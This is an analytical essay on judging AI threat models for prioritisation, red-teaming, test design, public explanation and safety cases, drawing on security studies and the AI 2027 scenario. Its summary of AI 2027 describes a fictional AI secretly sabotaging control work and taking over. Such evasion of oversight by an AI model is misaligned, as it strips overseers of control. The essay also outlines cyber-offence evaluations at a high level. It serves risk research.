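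The teams agreed more about how to rank the accidents than about how often they would happen. In the recalculated results, all six teams ranked a break in the equipment for unloading ships as the most likely accident, but their estimates of its frequency ranged from about once in 125 years to once in 77,000 years. They named four different accidents as the second most likely. A plant manager with money to guard against only the most likely accident would therefore have got the same advice from every team, but a manager with money to guard against the top two would not.

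This agreement was only about likelihood. The teams also disagreed about how far a deadly cloud would spread. Their estimates for the rupture of one pressurised tank ran from 570 to 3,800 metres, so they might have agreed less on a ranking by expected deaths. Some teams had also taken failure rates from the same sources, which makes their agreement less impressive. They had decades of records on pipes and tanks, while AI risk modellers have far less evidence to work with.

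The seventh team counted how many separate failures each accident would require, rather than calculating probabilities, and treated accidents that needed more failures as less likely. It put the ship accident among the least likely and a burst truck tank among the most likely, though the other six teams had all originally ranked the burst tank last. Lauridsen and colleagues explain that this team counted safety barriers without asking how strong they were, so an accident prevented by several weak barriers would rank as less likely than one prevented by a single strong barrier.

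### Right numbers in the wrong structure

The seventh team's mistake was in the model's structure (what it includes and how the parts combine), not in an estimate. Critics complain that AI risk modellers neglect structure. Modellers can refine a probability with surveys, prediction markets, expert panels and now language models, but they often put the result into a simple chain of steps without asking whether a chain is the right structure.

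The complaint is less fair than it was a few years ago. Jackson and colleagues, for example, compare SaferAI's approach with networks that show how causes affect one another. But they report no consensus on which structure suits which AI danger, and they warn that modellers choose a structure before estimating anything and find it hard to change later.

Suppose attackers can get into the water company's systems through a software flaw or by tricking an employee, and each method works 10% of the time. The company is considering whether to repair the flaw.

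| Structure of the model | Chance of a break-in before the repair | After the repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Includes only the software flaw | 10% | 0% |
| Attackers try both methods | 19% | 10% |
| Attackers choose one method, and switch if the company blocks it | 10% | 10% |

The 10% estimates are correct in every row, but the repair eliminates the problem in one model, roughly halves it in another, and has no effect in the third. The company could not work out which model to believe by refining either estimate. SaferAI's method can represent both attackers who try several approaches and attackers who must choose one. For simplicity, though, Murray and colleagues assumed that attackers had no chance of succeeding with an unlisted approach, which makes repairs look more effective than they are.

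A chain of probabilities also leaves out timing. Suppose attackers will become able to black out the power grid at some point in the next ten years, and the grid's operator will replace the vulnerable equipment at some point in the same ten years. If every date is equally likely for both, the operator finishes first half the time, so an analyst who multiplies the chances of each step and ignores the dates will overstate the chance that the danger ever arises by a factor of two. If nobody plans to replace the equipment at water companies, the analyst's estimate for water needs no such correction, and the analyst may rank the two threats in the wrong order.

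Partly because of such problems, Jackson and colleagues recommend using several models instead of one. They count it as a good sign when two models agree that one countermeasure is better than another, even if their figures for yearly damage are very different. The ammonia plant case supports this advice but also shows that agreement means less when the models are alike. The six teams that agreed on the likeliest accident had all calculated probabilities, while the seventh used a different kind of model and ranked that accident among the least likely. The seventh team's method was worse, but an official who had consulted only teams using that method would also have seen agreement.

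They also suggest averaging models, as weather forecasters do when they give more weight to models that have predicted well. AI risk modellers have no comparable record of predictions for setting the weights. An official may do better to keep the models separate, pay first for countermeasures that rank highly in all of them, and use some of the remaining money to find out why the models rank the others differently. For the water company, that could mean checking what happened after similar companies repaired a flaw, including whether their employees received more deceptive messages.

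## When is a threat model good enough for red-teaming and designing tests?

Red teams and test designers use a threat model to find failures before attackers exploit them or they cause an accident. A red team has one system to test and limited time, and it wants ideas about what to try. It doesn't need to know whether attackers are more likely to choose the water supply or the hospitals. Test designers want ideas too, but they also have to turn each one into an exercise that someone can score.

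In Yskout, Heyman and colleagues (2020), *Threat modeling*, Shostack's version of the process comes down to four questions, the last of which is "Did we do a good enough job?" For red-teaming and test design, the answer depends mainly on these qualities:

- breadth: the scenarios cover many different ways to fail;
- specificity: each has enough detail for someone to act it out;
- novelty: people run tests they would not otherwise have thought of;
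- traceability: a reader can follow the reasoning from the scenario to the measurement.

Likelihood matters less for designing tests than for setting priorities. Suppose the water company's website has a 50% chance of having a serious flaw, and its pump controls and backup system each have a 10% chance. A team has time for three tests, each of which will find the flaw in the system it targets if there is one. Attacking each system once will find 0.7 flaws on average, while attacking the website in the three most likely ways will find only 0.5, because all three tests will find the same flaw or nothing.

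An unlikely scenario still has to be possible and cheap enough to test. Suppose a test costs $1,000 and has a 2% chance of revealing a flaw that would otherwise cost the company $200,000. On average, 49 out of 50 such tests will find nothing, but the company will spend $50,000 to save $200,000. A scenario that leads the company to repair a flaw has served its purpose, even if no attacker ever tries it.

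How good the threat model has to be depends on what counts as success. A security team may be satisfied with finding some failures worth fixing. A regulator who wants to treat clean test results as evidence of safety needs tests that would find nearly all serious failures, which is much harder.

### From a decision to a test

Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, describe how to get from a threat model to a test. They work at Pattern Labs, a company that tests AI systems, and their advice comes from experience rather than experiments. In their example, an official has to decide whether to allow the release of an AI system that might help software developers without security training to attack critical infrastructure. The procedure has four steps:

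1. Define the decision. Experts will interpret the results for the official, who is concerned only with the next year and with infrastructure in one state.
2. Describe the threat and choose scenarios. The official is worried about developers who already work for the infrastructure companies. If the state has no nuclear plants, nobody needs to write a nuclear scenario.
3. Find the critical capabilities. These are usually bottlenecks for the attacker, the hardest parts of the work, or abilities that allow attacks on a much larger scale. An employee can already program and knows the company, so help with either matters little. The example therefore concentrates on getting from one computer to others on the same network while running harmful code.
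4. Set a threshold. The AI system crosses it if its code spreads through a test network and does damage in 10% of attempts. The test can use the security products that the state requires infrastructure companies to have.

Someone who disputes the result can trace it to the choice they disagree with. Gekker and colleagues want the experts to settle such disputes, especially those about the threshold, before anyone runs the test.

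The threshold also determines how many attempts the test needs, by the same calculation as for years without a catastrophe. An AI system that succeeds in exactly 10% of attempts has about a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row, so a test with ten attempts would often miss the danger. The test needs 29 attempts to bring the chance that the system fails every time below 5%.

Each step makes the test more specific but leaves something out. The example omits the skill of researching a company from outside, because employees don't need it. But if the official allows the release, outsiders can use the AI system too, and the test won't measure how much it helps them. Gekker and colleagues recommend refining the threat models over time and combining many tests that partly overlap, so an official who stopped after one scenario would be at fault for the gap.

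### How a vague threat model spoils a test

Suppose test designers put a known flaw into a program and ask an AI system to find it. If the system's training data included a description of the flaw, it may reproduce the answer from that data. If it can search the internet, it may look the answer up. But cutting off the internet makes the test unrealistic, because real attackers have internet access.

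A precise threat model can resolve much of this dilemma. An amateur who attacks companies that are slow to install updates needs only published flaws. Looking them up is part of the attack, so the test should allow it. A test of whether the AI system can discover unknown flaws needs a flaw that nobody has published. If the threat model states only that "AI helps hackers find flaws", the designer can't tell which test to build.

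The threat model also affects how a test should be scored. Suppose an AI system always completes nine steps of an attack but fails at the tenth. A pass-or-fail test gives it zero, which is reasonable if the threat is an AI system acting alone. If the threat is a person using AI, that person may be able to do the tenth step, so the designers should score each step separately.

Sometimes a test has little to do with the threat. Gekker and colleagues point out that several research teams measured AI systems' hacking ability with problems from a well-known security competition, but some of those problems were general computer science puzzles, such as finding a path through a maze. A high score on these puzzles doesn't indicate that a system is dangerous.

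European regulators face the same problem with legal consequences. The EU's *AI Act* requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI systems to evaluate them for large-scale risks, and EU law forbids regulators to impose burdens that are useless or excessive. After a series of workshops convened by the European Commission's AI Office, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, proposed four criteria for a suitable evaluation:

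- realistic: it reflects real conditions, such as incomplete information and human behaviour;
- sensitive: it can detect meaningful changes in performance, so it is neither so easy that every system passes nor so hard that every system fails;
- specific: it measures something that matters to the risk in question, such as a step in an attack;
- rigorous: it follows the standards of measurement science, so that the result is valid and repeatable.

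These agree closely with the advice of Gekker and colleagues, but the agreement is not independent, since Dan Lahav co-wrote both papers.

Mougan and colleagues apply the criteria to a scenario in which an attacker uses AI to find and exploit unknown flaws in publicly available code. They compare three sets of tests:

| Test | What the AI system has to do | Cost | What the result is good for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
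| HonestCyberEval | Find and exploit artificial flaws after being shown the relevant code | Low | Failure is informative, success only a weak sign of risk |
| BountyBench | Carry out a range of tasks under conditions close to those of security experts | Higher | Shows how far the system gets and where it fails |
| CyberGym | Find and exploit flaws from start to finish, across a larger and more varied set | Apparently the highest | Gives the most reliable measurement |

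HonestCyberEval is the least realistic of the three but can be the right one to start with. If an AI system can't find a flaw when shown where to look, it probably can't find one in a real attack, and the regulator may not need to demand a more expensive test. An unrealistic test can therefore be enough to rule out a danger. If the system does find the flaw with that help, the result isn't enough to show that the danger is real.

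This works only if the test is easier than the real attack in every way that matters. A test that points to the flaw but withholds internet access or a human partner is easier in one respect and harder in others, so failing it is weaker evidence. Mougan and colleagues leave the minimum for each criterion to case-by-case judgement.

### Searching by category and searching by story

A test designer can't design a test for a scenario that nobody has thought of. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from the nuclear and aerospace industries that is meant to reduce the number of missed scenarios. Assessors work through a long list of an AI system's features under four headings: its capabilities, its specialised knowledge, its affordances (what it can connect to and act on), and the parts of society or nature it could affect.

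For each feature, they hold everything else fixed and ask what harm would become possible if that feature were as strong as it plausibly could be. For knowledge of psychology, for instance, they might think of AI-written messages that deceive a particular employee, the attack that the water company's analysts forgot in an earlier example.

Assessors also have to consider harm from both the AI system's competence and its incompetence. A system that helps run the water company's pumps could do damage by carrying out a harmful instruction well, or by misreading a sensor. People who think mainly about attackers could easily miss the second danger. The assessors then trace each path from the feature to the harm, and from the harm back to its causes. They place each path's severity and likelihood in broad bands and record their evidence and assumptions, so a test designer can see which steps nobody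 has measured.

Wisakanto and colleagues put breadth before depth. They prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. This approach suits early red-teaming, but a mediocre answer may not be specific enough to build a test from.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, start from detailed stories instead. They worry about what they call the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that nothing worse can happen than what already has. They divide catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have only imagined, and those nobody has imagined yet. To move events out of the last group, one team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates its probability and cost. An agency publishes the results, and the process starts again.

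Their model is an exercise that the US government already runs for terrorism insurance. The government asked insurers to imagine a car bomb spreading radioactive material from a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday, with the wind from the southwest. The insurers had to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

That exact attack had practically no chance of happening, but this hardly matters for finding weaknesses. An insurer that works through the story has to check which customers are downwind, and may discover that it has insured too many buildings in one district. A vaguer question about "terrorism in a large city" would not prompt anyone to check where the insured buildings are.

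Carpenter and colleagues also calculate what an analyst loses by not speculating. Suppose a type of catastrophe happens λ times a year on average and costs ξ each time, and the analyst has a probability π of taking it into account anyway. The analyst then underestimates the expected yearly loss by

(1 − π) × λ × ξ.

For a catastrophe that happens once a century and costs $2 billion, λ × ξ is $20 million a year. If π is 25%, the analyst's estimate is on average $15 million a year too low.

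This result follows almost directly from the assumption that the underwriters' errors average out to zero. If vivid stories make them overestimate probabilities, adding more stories could make the total worse. Carpenter and colleagues argue that their process would reduce exaggerated fears, partly because it keeps the storytellers and the underwriters apart. Separating them seems sensible, since someone who has spent a month making a disaster believable is badly placed to judge its probability.

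It is harder to decide what the probability refers to. If the underwriters estimate the chance of one exact story, the probabilities of even hundreds of stories will total almost zero. The stories will overlap if the underwriters instead estimate the chance of anything similar, and the agency may count the same danger twice. The Atlanta exercise avoided this problem by asking only for losses, and a red team can avoid it by using the stories without the probabilities.

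Neither method has a measured record of finding AI failures. Wisakanto and colleagues were running the first user tests of an early version of their workbook, and Carpenter and colleagues offer mathematics rather than a trial. For test design, the two methods look more useful together, because categories show which kinds of failure still have no story, and a story supplies the details that a test needs. Writers should also produce some stories without using the categories, because the worst combinations may not fit any of them.

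### What threat modelling has achieved in security

Better evidence comes from computer security. In *The Battle for New York*, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues taught threat modelling in 2017 to 25 people at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computers. None of them had applied such a method before. After a one-hour class, each person analysed their own job in an individual session, which took 37 minutes on average. They identified the asset their work most depended on, listed what it needed to function, asked who or what could take those things away, and planned defences.

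The participants proposed 147 defensive measures. They said 33% were new, 31% improved on existing defences, and 36% were already in place. Two senior leaders judged that 24 of the 25 plans would address the threats they described, and that 16 were detailed enough to carry out immediately. Stevens and colleagues added an invented plan to check that the leaders were paying attention, and both leaders rejected it.

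The city then carried out many of the proposals. Stevens and colleagues had access to its records for three of them:

| Change | Result after 120 days |
| --- | --- |
| Monitoring software on 1,331 machines that had none | Staff detected and responded to 541 intrusion attempts, 59 of them critical |
| A second login check for 80 accounts | The check stopped attackers from taking over five accounts with special privileges |
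| A 24-hour trial in which 17 outside researchers looked for flaws | They found three unknown flaws in a public web server, which the city repaired |

There was no comparison group, so we can't tell how much of this the city would have done anyway. The participants were volunteers, and the leaders who judged the plans worked for the same organisation. A second login check is standard advice, and a different kind of training might have prompted it too. But the organisation had been following the official security standards and still lacked these defences, which suggests the exercise added something.

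Forecasting scores would not have measured most of this. A threat model could have been perfectly accurate and still led to no new work if it described only the dangers addressed by the 36% of measures already in place. Participants also planned for power cuts and for typing mistakes in important settings. The city now requires a second person to check changes to those settings, and whether a mistake happened within 120 days is weak evidence of whether that requirement was sensible.

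Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen report less encouraging results in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, which observed 57 final-year master's students in computer science over three years of a university course. The students used STRIDE, a Microsoft method named after six kinds of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying one's actions), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. They applied it to an online newspaper system, using lists of example threats for each part of their diagram.

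Scandariato and colleagues measured how many valid threats students found per hour, how many incorrect threats they listed and how many threats they overlooked. They concluded that STRIDE is fairly easy to learn but takes a lot of time, and that many threats go undetected. The students were beginners analysing documents about a system they had never worked with, while the New York staff knew their own system well.

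The two results are compatible because the studies used different standards of success. In New York, a method succeeded if it found some weaknesses worth fixing. Scandariato and colleagues also asked how many threats the students missed, which is closer to what a regulator needs to know about an AI system. A method can meet the New York standard and still miss far too many threats for a regulator's purposes.

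When people consider risk may also affect which threats they find. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) reports an industrial case study comparing a technique that considers risk from the start with one that leaves it until the end. The group that considered risk first found twice as many high-priority threats and wrote more detailed attack scenarios. The other group found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early. Tuma and colleagues found no difference in how productively the groups discovered high-priority threats, so the first group's extra time may explain much of the gap. A red team with a fixed deadline therefore can't count on doubling its high-priority findings just by considering risk first.

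### When the list becomes a checklist

A good threat model usually goes wrong in red-teaming and test design when people stop adding to it. Once they have turned a list of scenarios into a set of tests, they find it convenient to run the same tests on every new AI system and compare the scores. Developers learn which tests to prepare for. Over time, people start to see repeated passes as evidence that a system is safe, although nobody has tested anything missing from the original list.

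One New York participant complained that compliance with official standards was "only as good as your last assessment", and several said that nobody applied the standards often enough. AI systems change faster than a city's computers. A list written for AI systems that only answer questions will have no test for what they might do once they can operate a computer.

More detailed categories do not solve the problem by themselves. Scandariato's students had lists of example threats for every part of their diagram and still overlooked many. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether they would have missed more without the lists. Wisakanto and colleagues admit that their own categories may stop assessors from imagining unusual dangers. Making threat modelling compulsory may not help either. In a report published by the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, 2025), many practitioners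 said that a development team's own motivation mattered more than a requirement. Organisations also had trouble deciding how much to cover and following up on what they found.

One remedy is to reserve some of the time for people who have not seen the list. The New York employee who proposed bringing in outside researchers did so because automated scanning tools can miss complicated flaws. The researchers found three in a day.

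A red team can also estimate how much it has missed, with a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose two teams search the same system separately. One finds 20 threats, the other finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second team has found half of the first team's threats, so it has probably found about half of all the threats there are:

estimated total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the teams have found 25 different threats, which leaves about five undiscovered. This estimate assumes that all threats are equally easy to find and that the teams work independently. If both teams had used the same checklist, they might have had 14 threats in common instead of 10. They would then have found 21 different threats, and the estimated total would also be about 21, so the search would look complete even if the checklist had left out many threats.

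## When is a threat model good enough for explaining a danger to others?

A red team that finds a serious threat still has to explain it to the people who can act on it, such as officials, colleagues in another department or voters. Most of them took no part in the search. The explanation succeeds if they correctly understand how the harm could happen.

Suppose an analyst describes the attack on the water company to a town council. Afterwards a councillor should understand how the attack works well enough to see why repairing the software won't stop an attacker who tricks an employee into giving away a password. She should know whether the analyst thinks such an attack is likely this year or only possible. She shouldn't leave with false beliefs, such as that AI can now poison a reservoir by itself. Unlike a regulator's tests, the explanation doesn't have to cover every way into the company,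 and it can leave out exact probabilities if the council needs only a rough idea.

Persuading the council is not enough, because false stories persuade people too. If a frightening story convinces 60% of listeners whether or not the danger is real, being convinced by it is no evidence that the danger is real. A good explanation should be less convincing if its claims are false, so it should give people facts they can check and steps they can dispute. In a LessWrong discussion, *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a commenter who had helped with the best-known AI scenario defended it on these grounds. A good explanation can also make people less worried, as it would for a councillor who had feared for the reservoir.

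### A story that is also a forecast

That scenario is *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues of the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

In the story, an American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own AI research. China steals one of its best systems, which tightens the race between the two countries. By late 2027, AI does nearly all of OpenBrain's research, and the staff find signs that the newest system, Agent-4, is secretly sabotaging work on keeping it under control. A committee from the company and the government has to decide whether to slow down while a Chinese rival is two months behind. In one ending, they carry on, Agent-4 designs a successor that shares its goals, and in 2030 AI kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, they switch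 to a safer way of building AI, and it works, though they could not be confident that it would.

A scenario can serve some purposes well and others badly, and Kokotajlo and colleagues had several purposes for AI 2027. On its website they write "Our goal is predictive accuracy", but they also invite people to argue with the story and offer prizes for the best alternatives. When Kokotajlo and Lifland posted it on a forum, they expressed a more modest hope, that it would "rhyme with reality enough to help us all prepare". In AXRP's podcast interview *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland added that scenarios are good for reaching a wide audience because they feel more real than an abstract argument.

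### Detail makes a story less likely and easier to believe

Any story as detailed as this one is almost certainly wrong. Suppose there is a 10% chance that attackers using AI will cut off a town's water in the next five years. In 40% of such cases they start by tricking an employee, and a quarter of those attacks happen during a heatwave. The chance of the whole story is

10% × 40% × 25% = 1%.

The story is ten times less likely than the bare claim, but many people will find it more believable. Psychologists call this the conjunction effect. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. An invasion and a break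 together can't be more likely than a break alone, but the second group's estimates were about three times as high, probably because the invasion supplied a reason for the break.

Choosing the most likely event at every point doesn't solve the problem. Lifland told AXRP that if something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely outcome will never include it. Over two years, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%, so the uneventful story is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. Lifland thought the team should perhaps have included more strange events, but expected critics to object to each one.

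Vague stories avoid these errors, but people learn very little from them. If the analyst says only that "AI could endanger the water supply", the councillor can't tell which defence to pay for. Lifland's team also learned from writing out the details. They tried to write a hopeful ending in which the world slowed down for longer than two or three months, and couldn't make the politics believable. They would have missed this difficulty if they had written only that governments could always slow down.

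Writers can keep the detail if they show readers which parts the danger depends on. For *AI 2027*, a rough sorting might look like this:

| Detail in the story | If it turned out otherwise |
| --- | --- |
| AI takes over AI research | The sudden acceleration would not happen, and most of the plot would go with it |
| The AI has goals its makers did not intend, and they can't confirm this in time | AI would be very powerful, but would have no reason to take over |
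| China steals an advanced system | OpenBrain would have a longer lead and could slow down more easily |
| It happens in 2027 | The danger would be the same, but people would have more or less time to prepare |
| The AI uses a biological weapon | People would already have lost control, so another method would do |

A reader who concludes from the last row that the main remedy is tighter security at biology laboratories has misunderstood the story. The website helps somewhat with this kind of sorting. According to boxes beside the text, the forecast is much firmer up to the end of 2026 than afterwards, and the changes in 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. The boxes also describe the AI's exact goals as a guess, and Lifland recalls giving that guess perhaps a 10 or 20% chance of being right.

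### The curve behind the date

The website also linked to a numerical model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's coding work about 30 times faster and more cheaply than a person. One version of the model worked like this:

1. Start with AI's "time horizon", which METR measures by timing people on software tasks. If an AI system succeeds at 80% of tasks that take a person an hour, its 80% time horizon is one hour. The model began in 2025 with 15 minutes.
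2. Choose the horizon that would amount to a superhuman coder. Lifland chose ten years, and another forecaster chose six weeks.
3. Project the growth. The first doubling takes 4.5 months. The forecasters gave about a 40% chance that later doublings would take equally long, and about the same chance that each would take 10% less time than the last.
4. Add a few months for the system to become cheap, then shorten the whole period because AI will be speeding up the research.

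The forum writer titotal, a computational physicist, took this apart in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). The main target was the curve with shrinking doubling times. Adding up the time for all the doublings gives

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

This means that AI would go through infinitely many doublings in less than four years, so it would reach any horizon by then, whatever its ability at the start. Here is how long the two curves take to reach Lifland's ten-year horizon, counting 2,000 working hours in a year and leaving out the fourth step:

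| Time horizon at the start | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |

With the second curve, a starting ability 60 billion times lower delays the superhuman coder by only eight months. A Reddit reader ran the team's simulation with the 15-nanosecond start, and the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026.

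Titotal accepts that an infinity of this kind doesn't prove a curve wrong, because the curve might be a fair approximation for a few years. But such a curve needs good evidence, and the arguments for this one were weak. One was that companies now release AI systems sooner after training them. Titotal pointed out that this would make recent progress look faster than it was, and Lifland agreed to delete the argument. The model also included no uncertainty about the 10%, although the answer depended heavily on it.

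Lifland changed the model in response, but thought titotal was too dismissive of this sort of forecasting. The team has since replaced the model. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead write that the time-horizon method has "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows which horizon would amount to fully automated coding, and disagreement about the shape of the curve leads to vastly different dates. They added two methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one on AI companies' revenue. They found it somewhat encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates, but the agreement is only mildly encouraging because the same few people chose the inputs.

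Most of this criticism concerns the forecast. Even if the curve is wrong, AI that does AI research could still produce a sudden acceleration, so readers who learned this from the story learned something correct. But part of the criticism also applies to the scenario as communication. Titotal suspects that it spread so widely because it combined a gripping story with research that looked rigorous. Many readers presumably thought that careful modelling supported the date, but in one version of the model, much of the answer came from a figure that nobody had justified. Those readers were misled about the strength of the evidence, and would have been even if superhuman coders had arrived on schedule.

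### What readers thought the date meant

The title caused a different misunderstanding. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year (the mode), not the year by which the chance reached 50% (the median). Suppose a forecaster gives 25% to 2027, 20% to 2028, 15% to 2029 and smaller chances to each later year. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, and the forecaster thinks there is a 75% chance that the forecasted event won't happen in 2027.

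Alexander explained this at the launch, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 while the team was writing, and others had later medians. The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, and "because it would be annoying to change". The year was in the title, but Alexander's suggestion to read the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario was in a blog post.

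Journalists misread the AI 2027 forecast. When the AI Futures Project published a new model around the end of 2025, the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the medians in the new one, which made the delay look longer than it was. The AI Futures Project corrected them in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), but admitted that the mistake was easy to make because it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently. eWeek reported in *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* that the team had predicted fully autonomous coding would "likely occur by 2027".

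The ending could also easily mislead readers into thinking that the whole team expects AI with the wrong goals to kill everyone. Lifland puts the chance of that below 50%, because keeping people alive would require very little from such systems, and says that many of the others were close to 50% when they wrote the story. The team wrote the second ending partly because they feared that with only one, readers would think them more confident than they were.

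The dates and numbers in the story by Kokotajlo and colleagues commit them to a forecast, because their website describes the story as a best guess and accuracy as the goal. They can fairly be blamed if the general pace is badly wrong, but not if the whistleblower in the story never appears. Climate storylines don't commit their writers to a forecast, since the writers usually say that they attach no probability to them. A writer who doesn't intend a forecast has to say so where readers will see it, or leave out the year.

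### How the forecast has done

Assessments of how fast AI was progressing relative to the AI 2027 scenario changed considerably during 2026. In February, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on the measurable predictions at about 65% of the scenario's pace. AI had scored 74.5% on a well-known coding test by mid-2025, against a predicted 85%, while OpenAI's yearly revenue had reached about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion. Some of the shortfall arose because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping researchers at the start. The team also admitted an error in a graph it had shared. Coding ability was growing at 66% of the pace shown on the graph but at 104% of the pace the model implied, so anyone who relied on the graph had the wrong forecast.

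By August the estimate was 70–90%. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used new METR figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI had sped up AI progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its earlier rate, five months ahead of the story. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. They all now expect that in 2027 an AI company will probably reach the point where it would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones.

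On this measure, the story did better than the more careful model that came after it. That counts against dismissing the whole scenario because of the curve titotal criticised, though it doesn't justify the curve itself, since a poorly supported method can give a good answer once. Forecasters at FutureSearch had worked on the original timelines forecast and found the story far-fetched, but a year later they wrote that many of its specific predictions had come "scarily close".

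The evidence so far mostly concerns how fast AI improves. There is some reason to expect the political parts of *AI 2027*, on which its endings largely depend, to be less accurate. According to Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, the technical forecasts in Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), held up, but most of the political and cultural ones did not.

Neither these scores nor the size of the audience, almost a million website visitors in the first few weeks, measures whether readers understood the danger. Lifland thinks people who came to AI safety through the scenario probably understand the threat better than others do, but was disappointed by how few good alternative scenarios people wrote. To test understanding directly, researchers could randomly assign people to read the story, a plain argument for the same conclusion, or an unrelated text.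 A few weeks later, they could ask which steps the danger depends on, how likely the writers think it is, and what would prevent it. If the story's readers were more worried but answered no better than the other groups, the story would have persuaded them without explaining the danger.

### Explanations that would help an attacker

*AI 2027* can describe its danger in full because no reader could use the description to take over the world. But readers could use a detailed threat model about misuse to cause harm. An account of the attack on the water company that names the flaw and how to exploit it explains the mechanism very well, but it also gives criminals that information. A few such details about biological weapons could do far more damage.

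Jackson and colleagues recommend "transparent and tiered disclosure" of risk models, with some readers seeing more than others. For the water company, the public could learn that attackers might use AI to write messages that trick employees, and that a second login check would stop many of these attacks. The company's engineers would also learn which systems are exposed. A regulator would see everything, including how well particular AI systems performed at each step of an attack.

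Explaining a danger usually takes much less detail than causing it, so a public version of a threat model that omits sensitive details can still explain the danger well. A councillor can understand why a second login check helps without reading a message that fooled someone. An analyst can test each sensitive detail by removing it and asking whether a reader could still explain how the attack works and why the defence would stop it. If so, the public version doesn't need that detail.

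Secrecy makes it harder to tell whether an explanation is honest. A developer could withhold a step because it is dangerous or because the reasoning behind it is weak, and the public version would look the same. An independent reviewer therefore has to read the full version and tell everyone else whether the public one gives a fair impression of the threat, including how likely the attack is.

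## What are safety cases supposed to achieve, and do they achieve it?

A safety case has to serve several people besides an independent reviewer. The engineers should discover flaws as they write it. Their managers want the evidence in one place and a named person responsible for each risk, and the regulator wants to know whether to approve the system. According to *Safety Case Development*, which draws on studies of industrial safety cases, their requirements often conflict.

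Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017), in *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"*, a report for NASA, collected what supporters claim for them. (An assurance case is the same kind of document, but it can also argue for other properties, such as security.) They found seven claims:

- assurance cases succeed where they are suitable;
- they cover more than conventional methods do alone;
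- they allocate responsibility better;
- they organise information better;
- they cope with modern problems of certification, which is official approval;
- they are an efficient route to certification;
- they give companies a practical way to show that they took reasonable care.

The claim about suitability is nearly true by definition, since few people would call a safety case suitable where it had failed. A company could get the certification and legal defence benefits even if its system were dangerous. None of the seven is a direct claim that fewer people get hurt.

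The NASA researcher Graydon has described several "schools of thought" about safety cases, and people differ over what a safety case is, how to use it and who should use it. It is fair to ask whether one document can do everything its supporters want. Neither Rinehart nor Graydon proposes the following criteria, but they fit five of the commonest purposes:

| Purpose | What would show success |
| --- | --- |
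| Making engineers find flaws | While writing, they find and fix dangers they would otherwise have missed |
| Organising evidence | A newcomer can trace any claim to its evidence, and can tell which claims fail if one test turns out to be faulty |
| Fixing responsibility | Each remaining risk has a named owner, who knows about it and has the power to act |
| Informing a regulator | The regulator tells safe systems from unsafe ones more reliably than it would from the same evidence without the argument |
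| Coordinating experts | Specialists in different fields, questioned separately, agree about what the argument depends on |

Suppose a water company wants an AI system to run its pumps. While writing the safety case, an engineer notices that nobody has tested what the system does when a sensor fails. Writing the safety case has helped to find a flaw, even if no regulator ever reads it. If consultants had written it instead, the regulator might have received an excellent document, but the company's engineers might have learned nothing from it.

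Real safety cases have often organised evidence badly. In every one that *Safety Case Development* studied, the argument became clear only after annotation and cross-referencing, though it often turned out to be convincing.

### When two purposes conflict

The worst conflict is between winning approval and exposing doubts. Suppose the engineer's sensor problem would take three months to fix. If she writes it down, the regulator will insist on the repair. If she leaves it out, there is a 20% chance that the regulator finds it anyway and delays the project by six months. The company therefore loses an average of 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 months if she leaves the problem out, compared with three months if she reports it.

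Honesty becomes the cheaper policy only if the regulator would find more than half of such omissions, or if the delay for hiding one is longer than 15 months. So the same template could produce frank safety cases in an industry with strict reviewers and evasive ones in an industry without them. (Many engineers would report the problem regardless, but a safety regime shouldn't depend on that.)

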